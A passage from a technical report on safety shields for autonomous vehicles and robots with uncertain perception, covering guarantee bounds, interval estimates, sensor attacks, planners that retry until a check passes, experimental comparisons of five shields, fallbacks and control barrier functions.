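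A shield could instead give each run a fixed budget of risk and block an action only when the budget runs out. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, studied such shields for systems that observe their true state. They prove that no shield can in general keep the risk of a whole run within a limit without ever interfering with a safe controller. In their example, the system moves at random to one of two states, each with probability one half. Each state offers a harmless action and one that leads to disaster, and the limit on the total risk is 0.5. A controller that takes the dangerous action in only one state is within the limit, but one that takes it in both is certain to end in disaster. When the controller chooses the dangerous action in one state, the shield cannot determine what the controller would have done in the other.

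A shield can avoid the problem by deciding in advance which of the two dangerous actions to allow. Heck and colleagues construct shields that make this choice step by step as they encounter new histories. These shields keep the guarantee for the whole run and allow more actions as they grow, but they can need many histories. They also assume perfect perception, so substituting them for Ω when the state is uncertain would not preserve their guarantee.

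### The certificate and the test runs

Scarbro and Mangal tested the interval shield on TaxiNet and on Obstacle, a simulated task with 50 states and three perception outputs, running each setting 200 times. The next table compares the failure-free runs with β^H, the largest value the guarantee could have, which assumes γ = 1. It uses the thresholds that gave the fewest failures.

| Task | Error rates in the simulation | β | Steps | Guarantee, at most | Runs without failure |
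|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Random within the intervals | 0.90 | 20 | 12% | 74.5% |
| TaxiNet | Unfavourable within the intervals | 0.95 | 20 | 36% | 73% |
| Obstacle | Random within the intervals | 0.95 | 25 | 28% | 94.5% |
| Obstacle | Unfavourable within the intervals | 0.95 | 25 | 28% | 92.5% |

In every row, the system failed much less often than the guarantee allows. This is partly because the proof is conservative, and partly because some runs ended early when the shield blocked every action. The last column counts these runs, about four in five in Obstacle, as runs without failure.

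The simulation always drew its error rates from within the intervals, so the main condition of both theorems held by construction. The results don't show how the shield would perform with a real camera whose error rates lie outside those intervals. For the Obstacle task, Scarbro and Mangal chose the intervals themselves instead of calculating them from images, so there is no λ.

### Does an α of 0.05 give 95 per cent confidence?

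In the derivation of the theorem, α is the probability that at least one interval in the table misses its true rate, and λ = 1 − α. Scarbro and Mangal report a significance level of α = 0.05 for the experiments, but they don't specify in the main text or the appendix whether this applies to the whole table or to each entry.

If the 95 per cent confidence level applies to the whole table, λ is 0.95. If it applies to each of TaxiNet's 256 entries, the union bound allows a total miss probability of up to 256 × 0.05 = 12.8. Since this is more than 1, the bound doesn't establish a positive value for λ, and the theorem guarantees nothing. If the misses were independent and each had a probability of exactly 5 per cent, all 256 intervals would contain the true rates about twice in a million attempts. The real chance is probably higher, because many of the true rates are at or near zero, where Clopper–Pearson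 intervals rarely miss, but the theorem requires a proven value.

This confusion is easy to make with far fewer intervals. The draft paper *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that 13 independent 95 per cent intervals are all correct only 51 per cent of the time.

The choice of α seems to matter less for how often the shield fails in simulation. Scarbro and Mangal varied α from 0.01 to 0.30 on TaxiNet and found that the threshold β had a much larger effect. However, if their α applies to each entry, 95 per cent confidence in the whole table requires an α of about 0.0002, one-fiftieth of the smallest value they tried.

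### Wrong dynamics and coarse states

An error in the transition probabilities T, which the shield treats as exact, affects the guarantee in two ways. First, γ may be wrong. Suppose the model gives every allowed action a 0.99 probability of keeping an aircraft in C, but the true probability on a wet taxiway is 0.97. With β = 0.95, the formula then gives a guarantee of 29 per cent over 20 steps, when the correct figure is 19 per cent.

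Second, the prediction step may give wrong beliefs that wide perception intervals do not correct. If the model leaves out the possibility of a pedestrian stepping onto a road that starts out clear, every belief in the envelope gives a pedestrian on that road a probability of zero, whatever the network outputs. Designers could also put intervals around the transition probabilities, as Skurka and colleagues do, but the prediction would then also contain products of unknowns, which would make the linear programs larger and possibly the envelope looser.

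The list of states can also be too coarse. The theorems concern a finite model, but a real aircraft moves continuously. Suppose one state covers distances of 5 to 8 metres from the centre line, the limit is 8 metres, and a certain action moves the aircraft outwards by half a metre. If positions are spread evenly over the band, the action takes the aircraft over the limit one time in six, so the designers enter 1/6 in the model. The model then uses 1/6 both for an aircraft that has just entered the band at 5 metres, which cannot cross the limit with this action, and for one at 7.9 metres, which is certain to. The true risk therefore depends on how the aircraft reached its current state, and the Markov assumption rules out that dependence.

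Designers can restore the guarantee by using the highest risk of any position in the band. In this example, that risk is 1, so Ω would forbid the action throughout the band, including at 5 metres. Narrower bands reduce this loss but add states, each of which needs its own test images.

### Error rates that change after testing

Confidence intervals account for the limited number of test images, but not for conditions missing from those images. Scarbro and Mangal use "deployment shift" for any difference between a state's measured and actual error rates, and their intervals cover only the part of that difference that comes from sampling.

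Suppose engineers test a network on 300 daylight images of obstacles and it makes no errors. The upper limit for the misreading rate is then 0.030. After one "clear" reading, the interval shield calculates a probability of at least 0.987 that the road is clear. This exceeds its threshold of 0.95, so it lets the car continue. Now the car enters fog, where the network's misreading rate for obstacles is 0.20. The correct probability of a clear road is about 0.917, so the shield should have blocked the action. Testing more daylight images would lower the limit even further below the rate in fog, and the claim of 95 per cent confidence would still be true for daylight.

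The shield cannot easily detect this change while it runs, because nobody labels the images during operation. If the change makes the network read obstacles as "clear", the outputs are the same as on a road with fewer obstacles. Designers can also test in fog and use intervals wide enough for both conditions, or they can use another sensor to detect fog and switch to a different table. Either method works only for conditions that the designers have thought of and tested.

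### One misreading over five frames

The belief update treats every frame as independent evidence, but glare or a shadow can cause the same error in several frames, as darkness did in the taxiway example.

Return to the two-state example, in which output o has a probability of 0.8 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2. Suppose that whatever the network outputs for the first frame, it repeats for the next four. Five outputs o are then exactly as strong as evidence as one. The shields treat them as five separate pieces of evidence:

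| | Belief in state 1 after five outputs o |
|---|---|
| Single-belief filter | 0.993 |
| Lower end of the envelope | 0.916 |
| Correct value, on the same error rates as the filter | 0.727 |

With a threshold of 0.9, both shields admit an action that is safe only in state 1, although its correct score is 0.727.

The envelope does not cover this case, even though it allows error rates to change from step to step. It would cover it if the probability of each output, given the true state and all earlier outputs, stayed within the interval. But in state 2, the probability of a second o after the first is 1, which is above the interval's upper limit of 0.4.

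Assuming independence greatly reduces the amount of testing that seems necessary. A car that must meet a threshold of 0.9995 after a single "clear" reading needs the 8,300 error-free obstacle images calculated above. If it may wait for two "clear" readings and their errors are independent, about 280 images are enough. But if the second reading always repeats the first, it adds no information, and with 280 images the guaranteed score is only 0.986.

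Designers can treat the five frames as a single reading, which gives the correct value of 0.727 but delays each update. They can also add the cause of the error to the state, for example by splitting each state into "glare" and "no glare" versions. This doubles the number of states and requires error rates for each version and a model of how long glare lasts.

Similar images also affect λ, because the formula for the intervals treats each test image as independent. Suppose the 300 obstacle images are frames from 15 short clips, and the network gets each clip either entirely right or entirely wrong. The engineers then have 15 independent observations, and the upper limit for the misreading rate is 0.46 instead of 0.030.

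### Deliberate attacks

Suppose an attacker finds a printed pattern that makes a network output "clear" whenever the pattern is next to an obstacle. The misreading rate under attack is then 1, even if the network passed a test with 9,200 ordinary images of obstacles. The interval from that test is still correct for ordinary images, but the test did not include the attacker's images. Scarbro and Mangal call some of their simulations "adversarial", but in these they only searched for unfavourable error rates within the intervals.

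To account for the attack, the designers would have to allow the network's rate of "clear" outputs when an obstacle is present to be as high as 1. If the prior probability of an obstacle is 0.3, the probability after one "clear" reading could then be as high as 0.31. No number of further readings from the same network would bring the guaranteed score to 0.95.

Extra sensors can help if the attacker controls only some of them. Secure state estimation assumes that at most k of p sensors are under attack. It does not assume which ones, or limit how wrong their readings can be. If three sensors measure the same distance and at most one is under attack, the two that agree give the correct value. When there are only two sensors and they disagree, there is no way to tell which one is wrong. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) shows that no method can correctly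 reconstruct the state once half or more of the sensors are under attack.

The state may be impossible to recover even when fewer than half the sensors are attacked. A system is observable if its sensor readings over time, together with its known dynamics, determine its state. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) defines a system as k-sparse observable if it remains observable after any k sensors are removed. For a linear system without noise, the state can be recovered exactly despite attacks on k sensors if and only if the system is 2k-sparse observable.

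The factor of two arises because an attacker who can corrupt k sensors can choose either half of a group of 2k. Suppose all the sensors outside this group read the same in states x and x′. If the true state is x, the attacker can make the first k sensors in the group read as they would in x′. If the true state is x′, the attacker can make the other k read as they would in x. Both attacks produce the same readings, so no algorithm can determine the true state.

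For example, a robot moving at constant speed might have two position sensors and one speed sensor. An attacker adds 4 metres to every reading of one position sensor. The readings from both position sensors still imply the same speed, so the speed sensor's readings are consistent with both. Only one of the three sensors is under attack, but the robot cannot determine its position because the system is not observable without the two position sensors.

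*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends the condition to attackers who also control some of the actuators. The system still needs enough redundancy for twice the number of attacks, and it may recover the state only after a delay. It can then also compute what the attacker did.

When the sensors have too little redundancy to recover the state exactly, a monitor can still use the approach of the support-based shields. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes how to find all plausible states (those consistent with the readings and the assumed number of attacks) and then compute a safe control input. The robot with the false position reading has two plausible positions 4 metres apart, and stopping may be safe in both. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) gives conditions,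 with a milder requirement on redundancy, under which a safe set computed in advance protects a linear system from every possible sensor attack.

These results replace the error rates with a limit on the number of corrupted sensors, and someone has to justify that limit. Three cameras that feed the same network do not count as three independent sensors if one printed pattern can fool all of them. When measurements are noisy, an attacker can also hide small changes within the normal errors. Checking the redundancy of a large system takes many calculations. For example, with 20 sensors and up to three attacks, there are 38,760 ways to remove six sensors, and each has to be checked.

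### Planners that search for a proposal that passes

Many planners propose several actions and carry out the first, or the best, that the shield admits. Wan and colleagues show that a check that is reliable for each proposal can still be unreliable for the planner as a whole.

In their example, a state has several components and the shield observes each with independent random noise. Action number k is unsafe if component k is positive. At the moment, all components are positive, so every action is unsafe. The shield tests each proposal by looking only at the matching component, and it wrongly admits an unsafe action 5 per cent of the time. If the planner submits actions until one passes, the probability that it carries out an unsafe one is

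1 − 0.95^n

This probability is 0.40 for n = 10 proposals and 0.92 for 50. The planner needs no information about the shield and no harmful intent. If the test errors are not independent, the probability for ten proposals can range from 0.05, when all the tests fail together, to 0.50, when no two fail together.

A particle-based shield can have this problem with a single action. In the earlier example with 500 particles, the shield wrongly admitted an action with a score of 0.94 about one time in five. If the shield draws new particles for each proposal and a planner submits this action ten times, the probability that the shield admits it at least once is about 89 per cent.

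The interval shield avoids this form of the problem when it computes the envelope exactly. It calculates the same score each time, and the first theorem already accounts for the whole history. If the planner bases its choices only on that history, each choice is still safe with probability at least β, no matter how many proposals the shield has rejected. The controller in Scarbro and Mangal's experiments meets this condition because its only inputs are the last ten outputs and actions.

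The guarantee can fail if the planner has information that the shield lacks. Suppose there are ten actions, each unsafe in a different state, and each of those ten states has a probability of 0.05. In the remaining half of cases, every action is safe. Each action scores 0.95, so a shield with that threshold admits all ten. A planner without extra information makes an unsafe choice 5 per cent of the time. But a planner that reads the raw camera image may recognise the true state, and if the unsafe action in that state is also the fastest, it may choose that action every time, making an unsafe choice in half of all cases.

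The fix is to certify the whole set of admitted actions together. Wan and colleagues call a shield setwise sound at a given risk level if the probability that the set contains any unsafe action is no higher than that level. Their first theorem shows that this probability equals the highest probability with which any planner can carry out an unsafe proposal. This holds because a planner with perfect knowledge can pick an unsafe action whenever the set contains one, and no planner can when it contains none.

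For a whole run, let r_t be the risk level at step t, and let η be the probability that the safety case made at design time is wrong. The probability of violating the safety requirement is then at most

r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T + η

This limit still holds if the engineers retrain or replace the planner, even in the middle of a run. It holds only if every action goes through the shield and a separately verified fallback takes over when no proposal is admissible. A rule that skips the check whenever the planner reports high confidence would violate the first requirement.

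To build such a shield, Wan and colleagues suggest keeping a set of states that contains the true state at every step with probability at least 1 − Γ. The shield admits only actions that are safe in every state of the set. If it applies this rule without random sampling, the only remaining risks are Γ and η, so the limit is Γ + η. With ten actions as above, a set of states with a total probability of 0.95 can leave out only one of the ten dangerous states, so the shield admits one action instead of ten.

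The formula does not grow with the number of steps, but the set of states becomes harder to construct. If designers obtain Γ = 0.01 by adding up equal risks over 20 steps, the set must miss the true state with a probability of at most 0.0005 at each step, which is as strict as the threshold of 0.9995 in the table above. The coverage must also hold for every planner, and conformal prediction does not guarantee this if its calibration data come from runs with only one planner.

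Their second theorem limits what any shield can achieve with ambiguous readings. Suppose an action is safe in state 1 and unsafe in state 2. Let r be the largest allowed probability of certifying a set with an unsafe action in state 2, and m the probability of leaving the action out in state 1. Let d be the total variation distance between the readings in the two states, which is the largest difference in probability that the two states give to any event. Then

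r + m + d ≥ 1

In the two-state example, d is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for a single reading. A shield that wrongly admits the action in state 2 at most 5 per cent of the time must therefore block it at least 45 per cent of the time in state 1, where it is safe. If each reading is as likely in one state as in the other, d is zero and the shield must block the action at least 95 per cent of the time in state 1. Designers can then try to prove in advance that the system never reaches state 2, look for another action that is safe in both states, or hand control to the fallback.

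## Failures, blocked actions and computing time in experiments

When readings are ambiguous, every shield must allow some unsafe actions or block some safe ones. Scarbro and Mangal ran five shields on four simulated tasks and measured how often each led to failure, how often it blocked every action, and how long it took to compute which actions to allow.

### Four tasks and five shields

The tasks differ mainly in how much one perception output reveals about the true state:

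- **TaxiNet:** an aircraft follows a taxiway for 20 steps. The model has 16 states and 16 outputs, but the outputs are often wrong.
- **Obstacle:** a robot crosses a maze of fixed traps, with a limit of 25 steps. The model has 50 states and only three outputs, so each output fits many positions.
- **CartPole:** a cart balances a pole for 15 steps. The model has 82 states and 82 outputs. Scarbro and Mangal deliberately degraded the perception, but an output still almost identifies the state.
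- **Refuel:** a rover crosses a grid in 30 steps and must not hit an obstacle or run out of energy. This is the largest model.

Obstacle and Refuel are variants of tasks that Carr and colleagues used. In the original Refuel, the rover gets noisy readings of its position and battery. Scarbro and Mangal changed the outputs to hide the variables that determine whether a collision or an empty battery is near.

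Four of the five shields appeared earlier in this report: the single-belief shield, the envelope, its faster sampling variant and the support-based shield of Carr's group. The fifth, the observation shield, evaluates each action using only the latest output.

In every task, the controller that proposed actions was a neural network trained by trial and error without a shield, usually for 500 practice runs. When a shield blocks the controller's choice, the simulation picks one of the admitted actions at random. If the shield admits none, the run ends and counts as stuck. A run fails if it reaches an unsafe state, and is safe if it reaches the last step. The results therefore record blocked actions only when the shield blocks every action at a step.

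Scarbro and Mangal tried nine thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 for every shield that uses a threshold, with 200 runs per condition. In half of the conditions, the simulation drew new error rates at random from the intervals at each step. In the other half, it used one unfavourable table of error rates, which a search had found within the same intervals.

### The fewest failures

The table shows each shield at the threshold that gave it the fewest failures, in per cent of runs:

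| Task | Shield | Random rates: failed | Stuck | Safe | Unfavourable rates: failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Single belief | 35.5 | 15.5 | 49 | 37.5 | 14 | 48.5 |
| | Envelope | 25.5 | 21.5 | 53 | 27 | 34.5 | 38.5 |
| | Sampling | 26.5 | 26.5 | 47 | 34.5 | 22 | 43.5 |
| | Observation | 8.5 | 91.5 | 0 | 8.5 | 91.5 | 0 |
| | Support-based | 9 | 91 | 0 | 3.5 | 96.5 | 0 |
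| Obstacle | Single belief | 16 | 52.5 | 31.5 | 12 | 56.5 | 31.5 |
| | Envelope | 5.5 | 80.5 | 14 | 7.5 | 78.5 | 14 |
| | Sampling | 8.5 | 86 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 79 | 12.5 |
| | Observation | 1 | 99 | 0 | 2 | 98 | 0 |
| | Support-based | 1 | 99 | 0 | 2 | 98 | 0 |

On TaxiNet with random error rates, the envelope failed in ten fewer runs per hundred than the single belief and completed slightly more runs. With unfavourable rates, the difference in failures was about the same, but the envelope got stuck far more often and completed ten fewer runs per hundred. On Obstacle with random rates, the envelope cut failures from 16 to 5.5 per cent, but safe completions fell from 31.5 to 14 per cent.

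The observation and support-based shields had the lowest failure rates, but never completed a run on either task. On TaxiNet, the support-based shield had no winning support at all. The aircraft's dynamics are not to blame, because the actions in the state-based table keep it in the safe set with certainty if the shield knows the true state. But almost every output can occur in states that need opposite steering, so every support the aircraft can reach contains a conflict. (A shield with no winning support has nothing to admit, so the 9 per cent of runs that failed may have done so in a first move that the shield did not check.)

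Even with the envelope, a quarter of the TaxiNet runs failed within 20 steps. Scarbro and Mangal think this is mostly because the task is difficult, since several positions stay plausible after each reading. A shield can prevent overconfident corrections, but it cannot recover information that the camera and network did not supply.

### The most completed runs

The ranking changes when each shield uses the threshold that gives it the most safe completions. With these thresholds and random error rates, the single belief completed 63 per cent of TaxiNet runs, the sampling shield 60 per cent and the envelope 53 per cent. On Obstacle, the figures were 42, 32.5 and 31 per cent. The single belief also came first on both tasks with unfavourable error rates.

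For TaxiNet with random rates, the single belief's best threshold by this measure was 0.90, where 36 per cent of runs failed and 1 per cent got stuck. At 0.95, the threshold in the table above, 35.5 per cent failed and 15.5 per cent got stuck. The stricter threshold avoided one failure in 200 runs but left 29 more runs stuck. Few designers would accept that trade, so 0.90 is the fairer setting for comparison. Per hundred runs, the envelope had 10.5 fewer failures than the single belief at 0.90, but 20.5 more runs got stuck and ten fewer were completed.

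Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a failure is compared with a stuck run. If a failure is less than about twice as bad, the single belief has the lowest expected loss. If it is between about two and three times as bad, the envelope does. Above that, the best choice is not to start, since an aircraft that stays where it is counts as stuck and cannot fail. Leaving the taxiway is surely much more than three times as bad as a delay, so on these figures neither shield makes this network fit to steer an aircraft.

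On CartPole, the four shields that ran completed between 97 and 99.5 per cent of runs and never got stuck. One percentage point is two runs out of 200. The envelope was too slow for the full set of tests, but it could have improved little on these results, because the state can be estimated well from one output.

Neither the envelope nor the support-based shield could run on Refuel. The envelope's linear programs took too long, and the support-based shield had too many reachable supports to list before deployment. At a threshold of 0.90, the single-belief filter had no failures in 200 runs but got stuck in 84 per cent of them. That result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.8 per cent. The sampling shield also had no failures at its lowest-failure setting, but it got stuck in every run.

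The observation shield, which uses the least information, completed 97 per cent of the Refuel runs at a threshold of 0.50, and the other 3 per cent failed. The danger is not visible in the outputs, so this shield probably intervened very little and the controller performed well without its help. Running the controller without a shield would test this explanation, but the comparison does not include such runs.

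### Chance and the choice of thresholds

With 200 runs per condition, chance can produce sizeable differences. The ten-point gap between the envelope and the single belief on TaxiNet is just over two standard errors, with a standard error of about 4.6 points. On Obstacle with random rates, the gap of 10.5 points is more than three standard errors and hard to explain by chance. With unfavourable rates, the gap shrinks to 4.5 points with a standard error of 3, so chance could easily have produced it.

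Scarbro and Mangal also picked each threshold by its result, and the lowest of nine noisy failure rates tends to be below the true rate. On TaxiNet with random rates, the envelope failed in 43.5 per cent of runs at a threshold of 0.85, in 25.5 per cent at 0.90 and in 34 per cent at 0.95. A stricter threshold can cause more failures if the random replacements for blocked actions turn out worse, but part of the dip at 0.90 is probably due to chance. At 0.95, the threshold that the table uses for the single belief, the envelope failed only 1.5 percentage points less often than the single belief.

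Other results for TaxiNet also suggest a smaller gap. In an earlier version of the comparison, the envelope failed in 40 per cent of runs and the single belief in 44 per cent. In a separate test with unfavourable rates, Scarbro and Mangal varied the significance level α, which sets the width of the intervals. The envelope's lowest failure rate was 27 per cent, with 19.5 per cent of runs stuck, and the single belief's was 29.5 per cent, with 0.5 per cent stuck. On Obstacle, both shields had their fewest failures at a threshold of 0.95, so the choice of threshold does not explain the difference between them.

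The unfavourable table of error rates may also have favoured the single belief. Wherever the envelope could run, Scarbro and Mangal searched for a table on which the envelope did badly, then reused it for the other shields. A table chosen to be unfavourable to the single belief might have caused it more failures, so the envelope's true worst-case advantage could be larger than the results show.

The search for unfavourable rates was also rough, because it tried only 100 candidate tables for TaxiNet, each with 256 entries, and scored each table on five runs. A table with a true failure rate of 40 per cent produces at most one failure in five runs about a third of the time, so the search could easily discard a bad table. On Obstacle, the single-belief filter failed less often with the "unfavourable" rates than with random ones. The results therefore describe one harsh case, which may not be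 the worst.

### Fewer failures or fewer journeys?

A shield can reduce failures by steering better or simply by ending more runs before anything goes wrong. Comparing it with cancelling runs at random helps separate these effects. On Obstacle with random rates, 47.5 of every hundred runs with the single belief did not get stuck, and 16 of those failed. Cancelling 28 of the 47.5 at random before they started would have prevented about 9.4 failures. The envelope left 28 more runs stuck than the single belief did and prevented 10.5 failures.

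The same calculation for each condition, per hundred runs and at the thresholds with the fewest failures, gives:

| Task and error rates | Extra stuck runs with the envelope | Failures prevented | Failures a lottery would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, random | 6 | 10 | 2.5 |
| TaxiNet, unfavourable | 20.5 | 10.5 | 8.9 |
| Obstacle, random | 28 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Obstacle, unfavourable | 22 | 4.5 | 6.1 |

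The envelope did much better than stopping runs at random only on TaxiNet with random rates, and that result depends on the threshold. Compared with the single belief at a threshold of 0.90, the envelope prevented 10.5 more failures, while stopping runs at random would have prevented 7.5 more. With standard errors of three to five points, the envelope may be more selective than these figures suggest, but the experiments give little evidence that it mainly stops runs that were about to fail.

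### Belief shields and conformal sets

Scarbro and Mangal also compared the belief-based shields with the earlier conformal shield, which receives a set of possible states for each image and admits only actions that are safe in all of them. For this test they replaced TaxiNet's perception data with data from the simulated robot that Scarbro and colleagues had used. The same network supplied a single output for the belief shields and a set for the conformal shield, so every shield faced the same images and errors. With random error rates, the results were:

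| Shield | Setting | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single belief | Threshold 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| Sampling | Threshold 0.80 | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| Envelope | Threshold 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Conformal | 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal | 95% coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% |

The conformal shield had the fewest failures at 99.5 per cent coverage, but only because it stopped nearly every run. Of the 29 runs it did not stop, 25 failed. At 95 per cent coverage it stopped no runs, and three quarters of them failed. The conformal shield treats each image separately, while the belief shields use earlier outputs to rule out positions, which gives them settings between these extremes. The results with unfavourable rates were similar.

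The comparison has several limitations. Scarbro and Mangal tested only three coverage levels, but six thresholds for the belief shields. They state that every entry comes from 200 runs, but their confidence intervals for the belief shields are as wide as 100 runs would give. The controller was trained with the original TaxiNet errors but now received outputs from a different network, which may be one reason the single belief failed more often than in the main experiment.

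Scarbro and Mangal also assumed no shift from the calibration data, so their experiment does not test the main theoretical objection to conformal shields, which is that they lose coverage when the system visits different states. The conformal shield could perform worse with a changed route or a new controller, and the belief shields could perform worse in fog.

### Computing time

Scarbro and Mangal timed one decision of each shield on a server with a 48-core processor. The times include updating the belief and checking the actions, but not the camera, the perception network or the controller. These are averages in milliseconds:

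| Task | Single belief | Sampling | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 0.009 | 21.2 | 83.1 |
| Obstacle | 0.032 | 67.0 | 643.1 |
| CartPole | 0.032 | 7.1 | Too slow for the full test |
| Refuel | 0.2 | 383.9 | Infeasible |

The envelope took about 9,000 times as long as the single belief on TaxiNet and 20,000 times as long on Obstacle. The envelope itself took nearly eight times as long on Obstacle as on TaxiNet. Obstacle has three times as many states, so the shield solves three times as many linear programs, each about three times as large.

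A system that makes ten decisions per second has 100 milliseconds for each. The TaxiNet envelope would leave 17 milliseconds for everything else, even on a server that few vehicles could carry. The Obstacle envelope would miss the deadline by more than half a second, in which time a car at 20 metres per second travels about 11 metres. These times are also averages, so some decisions take longer, and a shield has to meet its deadline every time. Designers could gain some speed by solving the programs for different states in parallel, since the programs are independent.

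Once running, the support-based shield is as fast as the single belief, at 0.9 microseconds per decision on TaxiNet, because it does the heavy computation before deployment. The sampling shield can run on all four tasks, but its computing time also rises steeply on large models. On Refuel it would make fewer than three decisions per second.

### Loose bounds or real ambiguity

The envelope blocks some actions that are safe even by the exact worst-case rule. On TaxiNet, its lowest scores are on average about 0.05 below the sampler's, which is as large as the step between neighbouring thresholds in the experiments. The failure results fit this estimate, since with random rates the sampling shield at a threshold of 0.95 behaved much like the envelope at 0.90.

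Scarbro and Mangal calculated one gap per run, apparently the largest in that run, and it was at least 0.98 in a tenth of the runs. If so, at some point in those runs the envelope guaranteed only a near-zero probability that an action was safe, while that probability was near one under every sampled belief. The sampler may have missed some bad beliefs, but a gap this large suggests that the envelope had become very loose.

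The looseness of the envelope's bounds seems to matter less on Obstacle. After the same history, the sampling shield allows every action that the envelope allows, and sometimes more. Yet with random rates and the same threshold of 0.95, 86 per cent of its runs got stuck, against 80.5 per cent of the envelope's. The difference could be due to chance, but if loose bounds had caused most of the envelope's stuck runs, the sampling shield should have got stuck much less often. A tighter envelope would therefore probably prevent few of these stuck runs. A fourth perception output that separates positions needing different actions might prevent many more.

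### When every action is blocked

The simulations end when a shield blocks every action, but a real vehicle may still be moving. In the taxiing model of Scarbro and colleagues, the aircraft can go left, right or straight, but it rolls forward at every step and has no command to stop. The guarantee for a whole run does not cover this case, because its proof assumes that the shield allows at least one action at every step. The outcome then depends on the fallback, which is the action or system that takes over.

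A poor fallback can make the envelope less safe than the single belief, because the envelope hands over to the fallback more often. If the fallback ends in an accident with probability q, the total accident rate on Obstacle with random rates is 0.055 + 0.805q with the envelope and 0.16 + 0.525q with the single belief. The envelope is then safer only if q is below 0.375. With unfavourable rates, the limit is about 0.20.

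Scarbro and colleagues suggest four responses and leave testing them to others: take another reading, go straight, halt, or alert a human operator.

Another reading helps if it brings new evidence, as the second output did in the two-state example. But if glare caused the ambiguity, the next image may contain the same glare, and the vehicle travels farther while it waits. Designers therefore need to limit the number of extra readings based on how long the vehicle can safely continue.

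Halting suits a taxiing aircraft or a warehouse robot, as long as enough room remains. In his warehouse example, Or calculates the stopping distance as

d = vτ + v² / (2a) + margin

where v is its speed, τ its reaction time and a its braking deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, this gives the 0.95 metres mentioned earlier for a robot at 1.2 metres per second, but only 0.76 at 1.0 metre per second. With 0.8 metres of reliable clearance, only the slower robot can stop with its full margin. A degraded mode, in which the system continues with lower speed or fewer permitted tasks, therefore has to begin before the shield is stuck. The system could enter it when only one action remains admissible, or when the best score approaches the threshold.

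Handing over to a person takes time as well. If a driver needs five seconds to understand the situation, a car at 20 metres per second covers 100 metres before the driver acts. The alert in the Tempe crash came far too late for that. Handovers can also be too frequent. If each TaxiNet step lasted a second and autonomous control resumed after every handover, the envelope's stuck rate of 21.5 per cent per 20 steps would mean about 39 handovers an hour. Scarbro and colleagues recommend measuring how often a system gets stuck before deployment, and a rate this high would be a reason to improve perception before hiring more operators.

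Stopping can be dangerous. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and a car that brakes in the fast lane may be hit from behind. Designers of such systems should therefore enter stopping in the state-based table like any other action. Suppose a car in fog has a lowest safety score of 0.70 for continuing, 0.80 for braking to a halt and 0.90 for pulling onto the hard shoulder. At a threshold of 0.95, the shield blocks all three. If the car then brakes by default, it takes an action that may be twice as likely to be unsafe as pulling over.

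In this situation, the shield could take the action with the highest worst-case score and raise an alarm. This would be too weak as a normal rule, but as a last resort it is better than a fixed default. The chosen action may still lead to a dead end a few steps later. In a scheme proposed by Or, a runtime check should return one of five verdicts (authorise, modify, block, fall back or escalate) and record the fallback it chose. He has not tested the scheme, but the record would let engineers see how often the last resort was needed and how it turned out.

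It is better to keep the system from getting stuck in the first place. Carr and colleagues do this by looking ahead and excluding actions that could lead to a dead end. Scarbro and Mangal's one-step check cannot do this. Designers can also let the system enter only situations where a fallback works without precise knowledge of the state. For example, a car cannot safely stop on a level crossing, so it should not enter one until it has a high guaranteed probability of enough free road on the other side.

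## Safety filters for continuous motion

The shields described so far handle only a few actions, such as left, right and straight. A car's brakes can apply any force within a range, and its position and speed vary continuously. Engineers often protect such systems with a safety filter, which replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one instead of blocking it. The filter also has to work from an estimated state. Its designers can trust the estimate, guard against every state within an error bound, or limit the risk under a belief.

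### The nearest safe command

A control barrier function is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the states that count as safe and negative in all others. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². From speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop, so with a gap of d metres

h = d − v²/10

is the distance that full braking would leave. At a gap of 20 metres, h reaches zero at a speed of 14.1 m/s, which is therefore the speed limit. If the gap may be 4 metres shorter than estimated, the limit is 12.6 m/s. A car that trusts the estimate and drives at 14.1 m/s when the true gap is 16 metres hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s, even if it brakes fully at once.

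The filter also has to act before h reaches zero, so it limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −κh

The designers choose the constant κ. The permitted rate of fall approaches zero as h does, so h never becomes negative. With κ = 1 per second, a speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 20 metres, h is 10. If the car accelerates at u, h changes at a rate of −10 − 2u. The condition then requires u ≤ 0, so the car may hold its speed or brake, but not accelerate. The filter therefore changes a commanded acceleration of 1 m/s² to zero and leaves a braking command unchanged.

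When the controller proposes several commands at once, such as steering and braking, the filter looks for the permitted combination closest to the proposed one. For many vehicles and robots, this search is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a small computer can solve many times per second.

### A margin for the largest possible error

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) adapts the barrier condition to estimates with a bounded error. In the example, if the gap were 16 metres instead of 20, h would fall from 10 to 6. The condition would then be −10 − 2u ≥ −6, so the car would have to brake at 2 m/s² or harder.

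For a more complicated system, checking every state within the error bound ε can be too difficult. The measurement-robust condition therefore uses only the estimated state and subtracts a margin:

dh/dt + κh − ε(A + B‖u‖) ≥ 0

Here ‖u‖ is the size of the command, A bounds how much an error in the state can change the part of the condition that does not depend on the command, and B bounds how much it can change the command's effect. If the car's speed is known exactly, A is 1 and B is 0. The margin is then 4, and the filter again requires braking at 2 m/s². If the speed is uncertain too, the effect of braking on h is also uncertain, so a larger command needs a larger margin.

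If the error never exceeds ε and a suitable command always exists, the system never leaves the safe set. This guarantee is deterministic. However, A and B have to cover the whole safe set, so the margin is often larger than the current state requires.

To obtain ε for learned perception, Dean and colleagues assume that the error in a state has the limit

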